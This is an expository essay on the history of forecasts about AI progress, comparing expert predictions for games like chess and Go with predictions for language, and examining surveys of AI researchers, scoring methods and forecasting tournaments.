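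Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People may do this to avoid admitting defeat, but Hofstadter and the reporter were also correcting a mistake about what a machine needs to win. After that correction, forecasters could learn very little from victories at chess and Go about when machines would converse.

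### Did AlphaGo surprise everyone?

Like AlphaGo's makers, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* reported that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. There is good evidence that some well-informed people thought so. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, which had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. When Wired asked him in 2014 how long a win without a handicap would take, he said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like to make predictions. In a Scientific American interview about the Fan Hui match, one observer said Go players had felt that reaching professional level would take "another 10 years or so".

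Levy's forecast of 2035 was far too late, but he had two sensible reasons for it. The first was the number of possible moves. The second was that strong players often cannot explain why one position is better than another. They say that a side has "better shape", which is too vague to program. Levy concluded that programmers could not make fast progress unless they could get this knowledge from the experts. AlphaGo did not need the experts' explanations because it learned from their moves. Levy himself attributed his error to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would take on Go.

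Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed this whole account the day before the match with Lee Sedol. He knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and the opinions he did know of were far from unanimous. He and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. One participant in a meeting of game AI specialists about a year earlier said that people there generally agreed a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, had told Brundage in 2015 that a superhuman Go program was at most five years away.

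Most of these counterexamples are recollections of conversations, published after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so they could have been chosen selectively, as could the quotations on the other side. Yamashita's forecast is better evidence because he made it in 2011, by extending the trend in the strength of Go programs, and missed by only a year. But progress slowed after 2011, and a new calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Shortly before the news about Fan Hui, MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* also suggested that people might be about to lose their lead over computers in another area.

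AlphaGo surprised some experts, as Brundage accepts, but not everyone, and it is impossible to say how many without a survey. A few still doubted AlphaGo after it defeated Fan Hui. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers, had co-written IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* in 2014, which allowed that a computer might yet become a Go champion. He still expected Lee to beat AlphaGo, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Lee himself thought the match would be "an easy victory", as Lee (2024) recalls in *8 years later*.

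Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's playing strength on different amounts of hardware, and he extrapolated from those figures to the thinking time allowed in the match. His estimate put AlphaGo at roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvements to the program. AlphaGo won four of the five games.

The same hardware figures help explain why a forecast of ten years had seemed reasonable. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The team of 15 to 20 people was also much bigger than usual. Coulom may have judged fairly well how fast small teams with small machines were improving, but he could not have known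 how much Google was about to spend.

Some people were also wrong about the method. In 2002 the editors of the chess site ChessBase discussed whether programming Go would lead to breakthroughs in simulating human intuition. They thought "a number-crunching brute force solution" was far more likely to come first, as it had in chess, according to the site's *Forget chess*. AlphaGo used a great deal of computing power, but it won by searching selectively rather than by brute force.

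### Turing's two dates and a bet for 2029

Turing's 1950 forecast for conversation was more modest than people often remember. He thought that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game well. After five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person, so the program had to succeed only three times in ten.

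Turing's prediction came true in 2014 or about a decade later, depending on how strictly one reads it. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to overlook its poor English and ignorance, much as ELIZA's role as a therapist had given users a reason to accept its questions. Language models passed the 30 per cent mark in controlled experiments by 2024. Turing also underestimated the storage needed. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 2,800 times the space he allowed.

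In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing seemed far less hopeful. The mathematician Max Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would be at least a hundred years. This is compatible with his earlier prediction, because fooling an average person for five minutes is much easier than fooling a determined examiner who can ask anything.

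In 2002, Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet on something closer to the harder version. Kapor wagered $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil wagered the same amount that one would. Three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges have to rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Five-minute experiments do not meet these terms, and the bet still has more than three years to run.

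Kapor argued that a machine without a body or emotions could not talk convincingly about human experience. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and researchers to copy the workings of the brain. Language models learned to converse from text, without bodies or a detailed copy of the brain. Even if Kurzweil wins the bet because his date was right, he will have been partly wrong about the method.

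### Researchers who changed their minds about language

In the same March 2016 article, Brundage wondered whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with a real command of language, trained on the company's enormous data. He found this hard to answer, and he had no curve for conversation comparable to the one he had drawn for Go.

In a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Planned Obsolescence, Hofstadter said he had thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind". Computers then improved at translation, began to give intelligible answers to difficult questions, and even wrote poetry. He compared his feelings to the terror of seeing a tsunami approach.

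As late as June 2022, he described in The Economist the nonsense that GPT-3 produced in reply to absurd questions, including a record time for walking across the English Channel. He then changed his mind about how powerful these systems were and how fast they were improving, but he still did not think they wrote well. In July 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that a text in which GPT-4 imitated his voice was nothing like him.

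Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in May 2023 that he had been saying for years that it would be a long time before a machine could explain why a joke was funny. While working at Google, he made up a joke and gave it to the company's language model PaLM, which explained it correctly. The joke could not have been in the training data because he had just invented it, although similar jokes probably were. He also told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

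Hinton had not always been a pessimist about language, although this makes him sound like a convert from pessimism. In 2015 The Guardian reported his prediction that computers would have common sense within a decade, and that Google was close to algorithms capable of natural conversation. This is hard to reconcile with years of warnings that machines would not understand jokes for a long time. The 2015 forecast was not far off for conversation, but it rarely comes up because the story of his conversion is better known.

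In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a detailed account of how he made this kind of mistake. In a 2009 podcast, he had said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He thought he was simply admitting his ignorance. Looking back, he saw that he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and had assumed in practice that things would stay as they were. Evidence he saw during the pandemic changed his mind, and he later took a job at OpenAI.

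Aaronson also recalls that in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, he thought someone should be able to build a far better chatbot than Eugene Goostman by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, decided they probably had a good reason, and dropped the idea.

At least one specialist had a reason for not expecting the boom. When Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen it in 2010, Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, answered that the theory of the time suggested such progress "should have been impossible" in the foreseeable future. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had not foreseen it in 2010, in 2016 or even in 2019. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, still doubted the reasoning behind Kurzweil's forecasts but trusted those forecasts more than his own because they had done better.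 These recollections come from people willing to admit a mistake on a blog, so they cannot show how common the mistake was, but they do show that expert knowledge sometimes caused it.

### Researchers who did not

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. Bengio told the United States Senate in 2023 that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, as Planned Obsolescence reports. LeCun has never accepted that language models are a route to human-level intelligence. His main argument compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child sees. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, more than a person could read in hundreds of thousands of years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about as much data through the optic nerve, at roughly two megabytes a second. LeCun infers that machines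 need to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

LeCun gave the example in January 2022 that if someone pushes a table, the things on it move too. He said that no text explains this, and that not even a "GPT-5000" would ever learn it from text. Language models were answering questions about this correctly by 2023. That does not refute his general argument, which is more about planning and acting in the physical world than about conversation. In March 2025 LeCun said that he was no longer very interested in language models. He left Meta at the end of that year to found AMI Labs, which builds models of the physical world, and he still held his view in 2026.

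In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws do not guarantee understanding. As a forecast of stagnation, the title was badly timed, because ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 a year later. In December 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would impress people and still make up facts, and it did both.

Marcus has also used humour as a test. In 2014 he wrote that no program could watch an episode of *The Simpsons* and say when to laugh, as any bright teenager can. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Brundage on ten tasks for AI systems. The first resembles the *Simpsons* test and requires a system to follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists. Other tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI systems can do at least eight of the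 ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

One correctly explained joke was enough to change Hinton's expectations. Marcus wants reliable performance across many kinds of task, and most of the tasks in the bet are far harder than fluent conversation. In September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he argued in The New York Times that scaling alone would not produce general intelligence, and he still holds that view in 2026. Both he and LeCun can accept that machines now converse fluently, because they are disputing a different milestone.

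### How the quotations were chosen

People remember forecasts that turn out to be spectacularly wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions explicitly selects for failure, since an entry can be "falsified" or "open" but never correct, so Levy's accurate date for chess could not appear in it. Hut's forecast of a century for Go is also missing, because every failed forecast listed from before 2018 expected progress too soon. The archive alone would suggest that researchers always expect too much of machines, while the quotations about Go alone would suggest that they always expect too little.

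The same person can expect progress too late in one area and too early in another. Hut's prediction for Go was about eighty years too late, but he also recalls that in the 1980s he and others hoped computers would soon act as assistants to astrophysicists. Hut writes that "soon" turned out to mean more than thirty years.

One remedy is for forecasters to publish all their predictions and score them. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) did this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Brundage scored 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50 per cent. He did best where he could extrapolate from numbers and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

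Another remedy is to collect forecasts by subject, whether or not they came true. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using a database of 257 statements, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of the decade in which the forecast was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and forecasts that had already failed were similar to those still open. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, since experts develop good judgement when they get quick and regular feedback, which nobody gets on a forecast for twenty years ahead.

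Their collection suggests that the long waits predicted for Go were unusual, and that people who name a date for artificial intelligence more often name one too early. But the collection is also biased, because someone who thinks that a machine with a human-like mind is hundreds of years away, as Hofstadter did, has little reason to publish a date. The 95 forecasts are also about human-level AI as a whole, so they don't show whether most researchers expected machines to master Go or conversation first.

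## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, everyone on a list gets the same question, including people who would never have published a forecast, so there is much less selection bias than in a collection of quotations. But the earliest surveys of AI researchers covered machine intelligence as a whole, without separating language from games.

In 1972 Donald Michie, who had bet against Levy four years before, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would have the intelligence of a human adult, giving them a few round numbers of years to choose from. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he reported a median answer of 50 years, which gives 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The match is mostly a coincidence, because ChatGPT fell well short of an adult's abilities and the closest other choices were 20 years and more than 50.

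The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that the median date for an even chance of a machine that could do most human jobs was 2040. The mean was 2081, because some people named very distant years. Müller and Bostrom also asked which fields would contribute most, and nearly half of the respondents chose cognitive science. About 40 per cent chose neural networks and 36 per cent chose large collections of data, both main ingredients of today's language models.

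### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected separate forecasts for language and games in a series of surveys. The first took place in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, as they describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The later surveys used nearly the same questions.

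| Round | Whom the team invited | Responses | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
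| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, gives that round's response rate and main dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

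Low response rates can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce this risk, the team kept its invitations vague about the subject and, in 2023, paid each participant $50. Only 7.6 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform people at everything, so enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate the sample.

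A bigger worry is that too few researchers in industry answered. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who had and had not answered in 2023, industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among those who had answered as among those who had not. Portfolio reports a similar warning that the 2024 survey probably reached too few staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The surveys therefore mainly record what academic researchers expected, although companies built the large language models and some of their employees had seen results before anyone else.

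In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory with ample resources would need less than a year to reach it. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would try. A feasible milestone may therefore remain unachieved for years, which makes some of the forecasts hard to grade.

### How three answers become a date

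The team asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups gave different forecasts, although the wording would not affect a perfectly consistent forecaster. In 2023, the first group gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

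The effect was smaller in 2016 but went in the same direction. In a regression that controlled for region, seniority and several other differences, Grace and colleagues found that respondents given fixed probabilities expected a wait about 29 per cent shorter (a coefficient of −0.34 on a logarithmic scale; e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so the team weights the two equally.

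Each respondent thus supplies three points, and the team draws a smooth curve through them. The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone being feasible within t years, the combined forecast of N respondents is the average

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

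and the published date is the one at which F(t) reaches 50 per cent.

This date can be later than the median of the individual answers. Suppose three researchers say that a milestone has an even chance of being feasible within six, seven and thirty years. The median answer is seven years. If the first researcher gives the milestone a 55 per cent chance of being feasible within seven years, the second 50 per cent and the third 2 per cent, the average is about 36 per cent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent only after seven years.

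This probably explains why the same forecast is cited with two different dates. The 2016 respondents predicted when a machine would be able to write a good history essay for a high-school class. The paper's fitted date is 2026, but Scott Alexander, a writer on science and forecasting, uses a median of 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Fitted dates are better for comparing milestones because they combine both formats in the same way for each milestone. But fitting a curve and combining the curves both involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

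Wording had a larger effect. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 for "every task" and 2116 for "every occupation", although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made the problem look bigger. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the difference. A single date from these surveys deserves little trust, but comparing two milestones is safer because the same wording and method apply to both. If a question format lengthens every predicted wait by the same factor, it changes the size of the gap between language and games but not their order.

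### Games and language in 2016

The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, including five games and five language tasks that can be fairly compared. It left out chess and the ordinary form of Go because machines had already mastered both.

| Milestone | Kind | Answers | Expected wait in years | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult | Game | 39 | 3.0 | 2019 |
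| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Game | 37 | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft II*, a fast war game with hidden enemies | Game | 24 | 6.0 | 2022 |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | Language | 42 | 8.0 | 2024 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | Language | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari video games | Game | 38 | 8.8 | 2025 |
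| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | Language | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | Language | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game to a layperson | Language | 38 | 10.2 | 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | Game | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 |

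Researchers expected the language tasks to take longer than the games. The median wait is 6.0 years for the five games and 9.6 years for the five language tasks. Adding the two other game milestones and five more language tasks, which range from answering simple factual questions to writing a bestseller, changes the medians only slightly, to 6.6 and 9.9 years.

The gap depends more on which kind of average is used. The mean wait is 7.8 years for games and 9.2 for language, so the gap shrinks to 1.4 years. The mean for games is raised by the task of playing Go with a human amount of practice, which researchers expected to take longer than any of the five language tasks. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. To match him after only 50,000, a program would have to learn far more from each game. Researchers therefore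 only tended to expect games before language, putting the language task later in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of one game and one language task.

No respondent ranked language against games directly. The survey asked a random subset of respondents about each milestone, and only 24 considered *StarCraft*. A difference of a few months between two milestones is therefore not meaningful, and even the gap of three and a half years is based on only a few dozen answers per milestone.

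The dates are perhaps more surprising than the order. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had been pessimistic, but the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave each of the five language tasks an even chance of being achieved within about ten years. The survey came a year before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and four years before GPT-3 itself. The belief that experts thought fluent machines were generations away is wrong about this sample, though it may be true of Hofstadter.

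However, none of the 32 milestones was open-ended conversation. Telephone banking comes closest, since the system must handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than a human would. But it rarely needs to notice sarcasm or a tactful refusal when a caller wants a new bank card. If asked, the respondents might have given a much later date for a machine that could talk well about a friend's disappointing novel.

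### Grading the forecasts

Alexander sums up the 2016 survey in his article's subtitle, joking that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts asked to predict it. Their forecast for the essay looks remarkably good if we use his date of 2023, since ChatGPT appeared a month before that year began. The fitted date of 2026 was about three years too late.

Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the same survey in early 2023 with the Brier score. He estimated that the experts had expected nine milestones to have happened by then, and he judged that ten had. Their score was 0.21, about as good as Brundage's for his own forecasts and slightly better than the 0.25 of a coin toss. As a group, the experts were neither much too early nor much too late. Levermore calculated that their score would have been worse, at 0.26, if they had expected every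 wait to be one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every wait to be two-thirds as long.

The same forecast can score well under one of these approaches and poorly under the other. A median of 2023 for the essay would look almost perfect if a grader compared the predicted year with the actual one. But in early 2023 that forecast amounted to a probability of roughly 50 per cent, which earns a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. Levermore also used the probabilities as respondents had stated them, without fitting curves. He often had to round down, and he thought this made the experts look a little more cautious than they were.

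The score also depends on a grader's decisions about which milestones have happened. If the experts gave a milestone a 70 per cent chance, its score is 0.09 if the grader counts it as achieved and 0.49 if not. Reversing that decision changes the average over 32 milestones by 0.0125. Three or four such reversals against the experts would eliminate their advantage over a coin toss.

Several milestones leave room for that kind of disagreement:

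- Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but it did not enter the World Series of Poker.
- DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of active *StarCraft II* players in the same year without showing that it could regularly beat the very best.
- A grader who wants a true explanation of a machine's moves has to know why the machine chose them. But the survey only required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and a language model can produce one that is fluent and wrong.

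On a generous reading, machines reached the game milestones before the language ones, as the researchers had expected. They reached the poker milestone about a year before its fitted date and the Atari milestone about five years before, when DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score on the standard set of 57 games in 2020. Language models later wrote passable school essays, about three years before the fitted date. Since machines reached milestones in both groups sooner than expected, the early essay result is only weak evidence that researchers underestimated language in particular.

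Researchers expected *Angry Birds* to be the earliest milestone, and their forecast for it was the clearest apparent failure. They expected machines to beat the best players by 2019, but no program had done so by early 2023. The reason may be a lack of interest in the game more than its difficulty. Small university teams entered the annual *Angry Birds* competition, while the laboratories with the most computing power worked on other problems. The respondents estimated when the milestone would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory that chose to try, so their forecast could have been right if no such laboratory tried.

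The Go milestone, which limits a program to 50,000 practice games, has the same problem. A company that wants the strongest possible program has no reason to limit its training, since more self-play takes only computing time. So if no program has met the milestone by the end of 2034, it will be hard to tell whether the task was too difficult or nobody cared enough to do it.

Meeting a milestone proves that it was feasible, but an unmet milestone is much weaker evidence that it was infeasible, especially if it has little practical value. Companies had strong commercial reasons to work on translation, essays and telephone banking, so a missed date for those tasks is better evidence that the forecast was overoptimistic. Counting unmet milestones as failures therefore tends to make researchers look more overoptimistic about games than about language.

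### Before and after ChatGPT

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019, between the first and second AI Impacts surveys (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They invited 2,652 people, of whom 524 took part, and contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. The group as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Among the people who answered both times, the combined forecast for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but they were too few for the change to be statistically significant. The expected wait for several near-term milestones had shortened.

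Researchers had had two years to read about GPT-3 when AI Impacts surveyed them in the summer of 2022. They nevertheless expected machines to be able to do every task by 2060, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the later rounds with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. This may be partly because people who expect something in about ten years keep saying so as time passes.

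The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within months, ChatGPT had arguably reached several language milestones that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away. It could write a presentable essay on the whaling industry and a short Python program that sorted a list. The Python forecast was probably out of date when respondents made it, since GitHub's Copilot had been writing simple functions since 2021.

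The 2022 respondents could have known their own field well and still given these answers. Many of them worked on machine learning problems unrelated to text, and some of the milestone descriptions were demanding. The Python milestone allowed only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples, whereas language models are trained on thousands of sorting programs. A respondent who took that limit seriously could reasonably have said that Copilot did not meet the milestone.

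The team's method of combining answers also contributed to this. The gamma curve starts at zero, so it can only place a milestone after the survey date. If half of the respondents think machines can already do a task and the rest think it will take ten years, the combined forecast is still a future date. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including any that its own staff might have considered finished, to keep the rounds comparable.

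In October 2023, researchers gave a date for machines that could do every task that was 13 years earlier than the one given about fourteen months before. Over the previous six years, that date had moved by one year. The dates for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were given earlier dates and 11 later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average remaining wait was a little over two years shorter.

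Events between the two rounds, above all the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most likely caused the shift. The team also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain it. If the releases were the main cause, researchers changed their forecasts much more after using a fluent system than after reading the paper on GPT-3, which had already shown most of the trend.

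Language milestones also moved closer relative to games. Grace and colleagues rank the tasks by how far their dates moved towards the present between 2022 and 2023. For the ten milestones in the comparison above, the order is:

1. Open-ended questions
2. Explaining game moves
3. Translation
4. Go with a human amount of practice
5. Telephone banking
6. The school essay
7. Poker
8. *Angry Birds*
9. Atari games
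10. *StarCraft*

The forecast dates for all five language tasks moved earlier by more than those for poker, *Angry Birds*, Atari and *StarCraft*. Any lead those four games had over language in the 2022 forecasts had shrunk or disappeared a year later. Go is again the exception, perhaps because its date was so distant that it had more room to move.

Forecasts changed most for the most ambitious writing task, producing a New York Times bestseller. In 2016, the fitted date for a machine that could do this was 2049. In 2023, respondents expected it within ten years. The 2024 preprint of the same study, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, lists the six tasks that respondents still expected to be more than ten years away: working out the equations of a virtual world, wiring a house, replicating a machine learning paper, researching and writing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems,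 and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Only researching and writing a paper is mainly a language task, and the difficult part of it is the research.

By December 2024, the expected date for every task had moved another five years closer, to 2042, according to Portfolio. The answers are now almost two years old and predate much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

### What language researchers believed about scaling

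*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences about a series of disputed statements. The survey ran in May and June 2022, just before the second AI Impacts round. Of the 6,323 researchers in the target group, 327 responded, or about 5 per cent. This is a much lower response rate than in any of the AI Impacts surveys, so the exact percentages are less reliable.

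Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques, using the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing.

Michael and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many of their peers would agree. The typical guess was 47 per cent, but fewer than one in five actually shared this great faith in scaling. A few prominent laboratories were publishing ever larger models at the time, and researchers could easily have mistaken those laboratories' confidence for the general opinion.

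The statement covers every important problem, including the translation of languages with very little written text, and allows no new techniques for the rest of the century. A researcher could easily have disagreed with it and still expected fluent chatbots by 2025, so the 83 per cent of language researchers who disagreed did not necessarily think something like ChatGPT was impossible. ChatGPT itself needed more than scaling, since OpenAI had added training on human ratings. But the answers do show that few specialists thought scaling alone would solve every important problem, five months before the release of ChatGPT, which was built largely on scaling.

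Researchers' misjudgement of their colleagues' views may also help to explain why the success of language models shocked so many in the field. Most researchers doubted scaling in 2022, but they heard that view expressed less often than it was held. A doubter would have thought that enthusiasts were already numerous and that doubters were resisting a fashion. Participants in the survey by Michael and colleagues made the opposite error about older ideas, underestimating how many of their colleagues considered linguistic structure and built-in expert knowledge important.

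The octopus thought experiment raised the question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Just over half of the participants agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. About two thirds agreed when the model could also learn from other material, such as images. Roughly half of the specialists therefore still found Bender and Koller's position at least plausible in 2022. These answers concern what counts as understanding, so a researcher on either side could have expected machines to converse fluently within a few years.

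## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasting tournaments rank or pay people by accuracy, whereas the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys lost nothing if they were wrong. Tournaments therefore need questions that someone can settle on a fixed date, such as what the highest published score on a particular test will be by 30 June 2022. Whether a machine can write a good history essay is harder to settle because it is open to argument.

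The reward also has to encourage people to state what they believe, as the Brier score does. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 per cent, it rises to 0.30, and if she says 50 per cent, it rises to 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Similar rules exist for quantities such as test scores, where forecasters spread their probability over the possible results.

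### The Hypermind questions of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Two of his questions were about MMLU and MATH, which are tests for language models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from high-school to professional level, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests. Two other questions were about recognising actions in videos and recognising pictures altered to fool a program. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results.

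| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. In August 2021, the best program solved 6.9 per cent of the problems. The 60 to 70 forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points by June 2022 and thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, according to Ajeya Cotra's 2023 review of AI forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. On the day of the deadline, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It solved 50.3 per cent, a gain of 43.4 points, which was about seven and a half times the expected gain. The forecasters had not expected the record to pass 50 per cent until 2025, almost three years later.

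The forecasters were also unlucky, because the record before Minerva was still about 7 per cent. If Google had published a few days later, the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The miss on MMLU is harder to attribute to timing, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached that score in March. Both results fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90 per cent probability.

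Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Minerva's score was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind predictions for MATH surprisingly high and suspected that most machine learning researchers would have given lower ones, though he had no recorded forecasts from them to check this.

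A year later, people who followed the field closely were doing much better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reported that the MATH record had reached 69.6 per cent, the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The combined forecast of users on the prediction website Metaculus was about as good as his. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 per cent when he wrote his own forecast, although he estimated that combining two published systems would already give 74.2 per cent. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 per cent.

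A participant in the Hypermind contest said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Even a contest with prizes may therefore miss what the best-informed people know.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

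By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes, all of which occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
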